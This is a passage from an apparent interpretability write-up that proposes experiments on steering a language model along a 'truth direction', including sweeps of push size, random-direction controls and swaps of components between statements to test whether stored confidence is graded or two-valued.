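| The push damages the model | Turns back toward zero | Predictions on unrelated text change, and other words take probability from the two answers |

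One experiment could test all of them:

1. Choose one kind of statement, with the model's unsteered log-odds spread evenly from about −6 to +6 and both true and false statements at each level.
2. Compute the mean difference on separate statements, since it usually steers better than a probe's direction.
3. Push each statement by at least 20 amounts in both directions. Keep most of the resulting scores within the range that ordinary statements reach, and add a few larger pushes to find where damage begins.
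4. Ask "Is this statement true?" in half the runs and "Is this statement false?" in the other half, to rule out a general push toward "Yes".
5. Record the log-odds between the two answers, their combined probability, the rescaled component along the direction, and the change in predictions on neutral text.
6. Repeat the sweep with random directions of the same length, and at several layers. A plateau that the later layers create should weaken as fewer layers remain after the push.
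7. Fit a straight line and a step to each statement separately, and compare their predictions at amounts left out of the fit.

This would establish how the later layers respond, but the stored signal could still be either graded or two-valued. To find out which, researchers could replace a statement's component along the truth direction with another statement's, as in the swapping experiments of the previous section. The donors should all be true statements, with confidences such as 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99, and researchers should average over many donors at each level to reduce noise. If the component stores degrees of confidence and the later layers use them, the recipient's log-odds should rise with the donor's confidence. If it stores only whether the donor's confidence is above even odds, all four groups should have the same effect. A hard cut-off in the later layers would also make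 the effects equal, so the swap is informative only if the first sweep found that the response varies over the range of the donors' scores.
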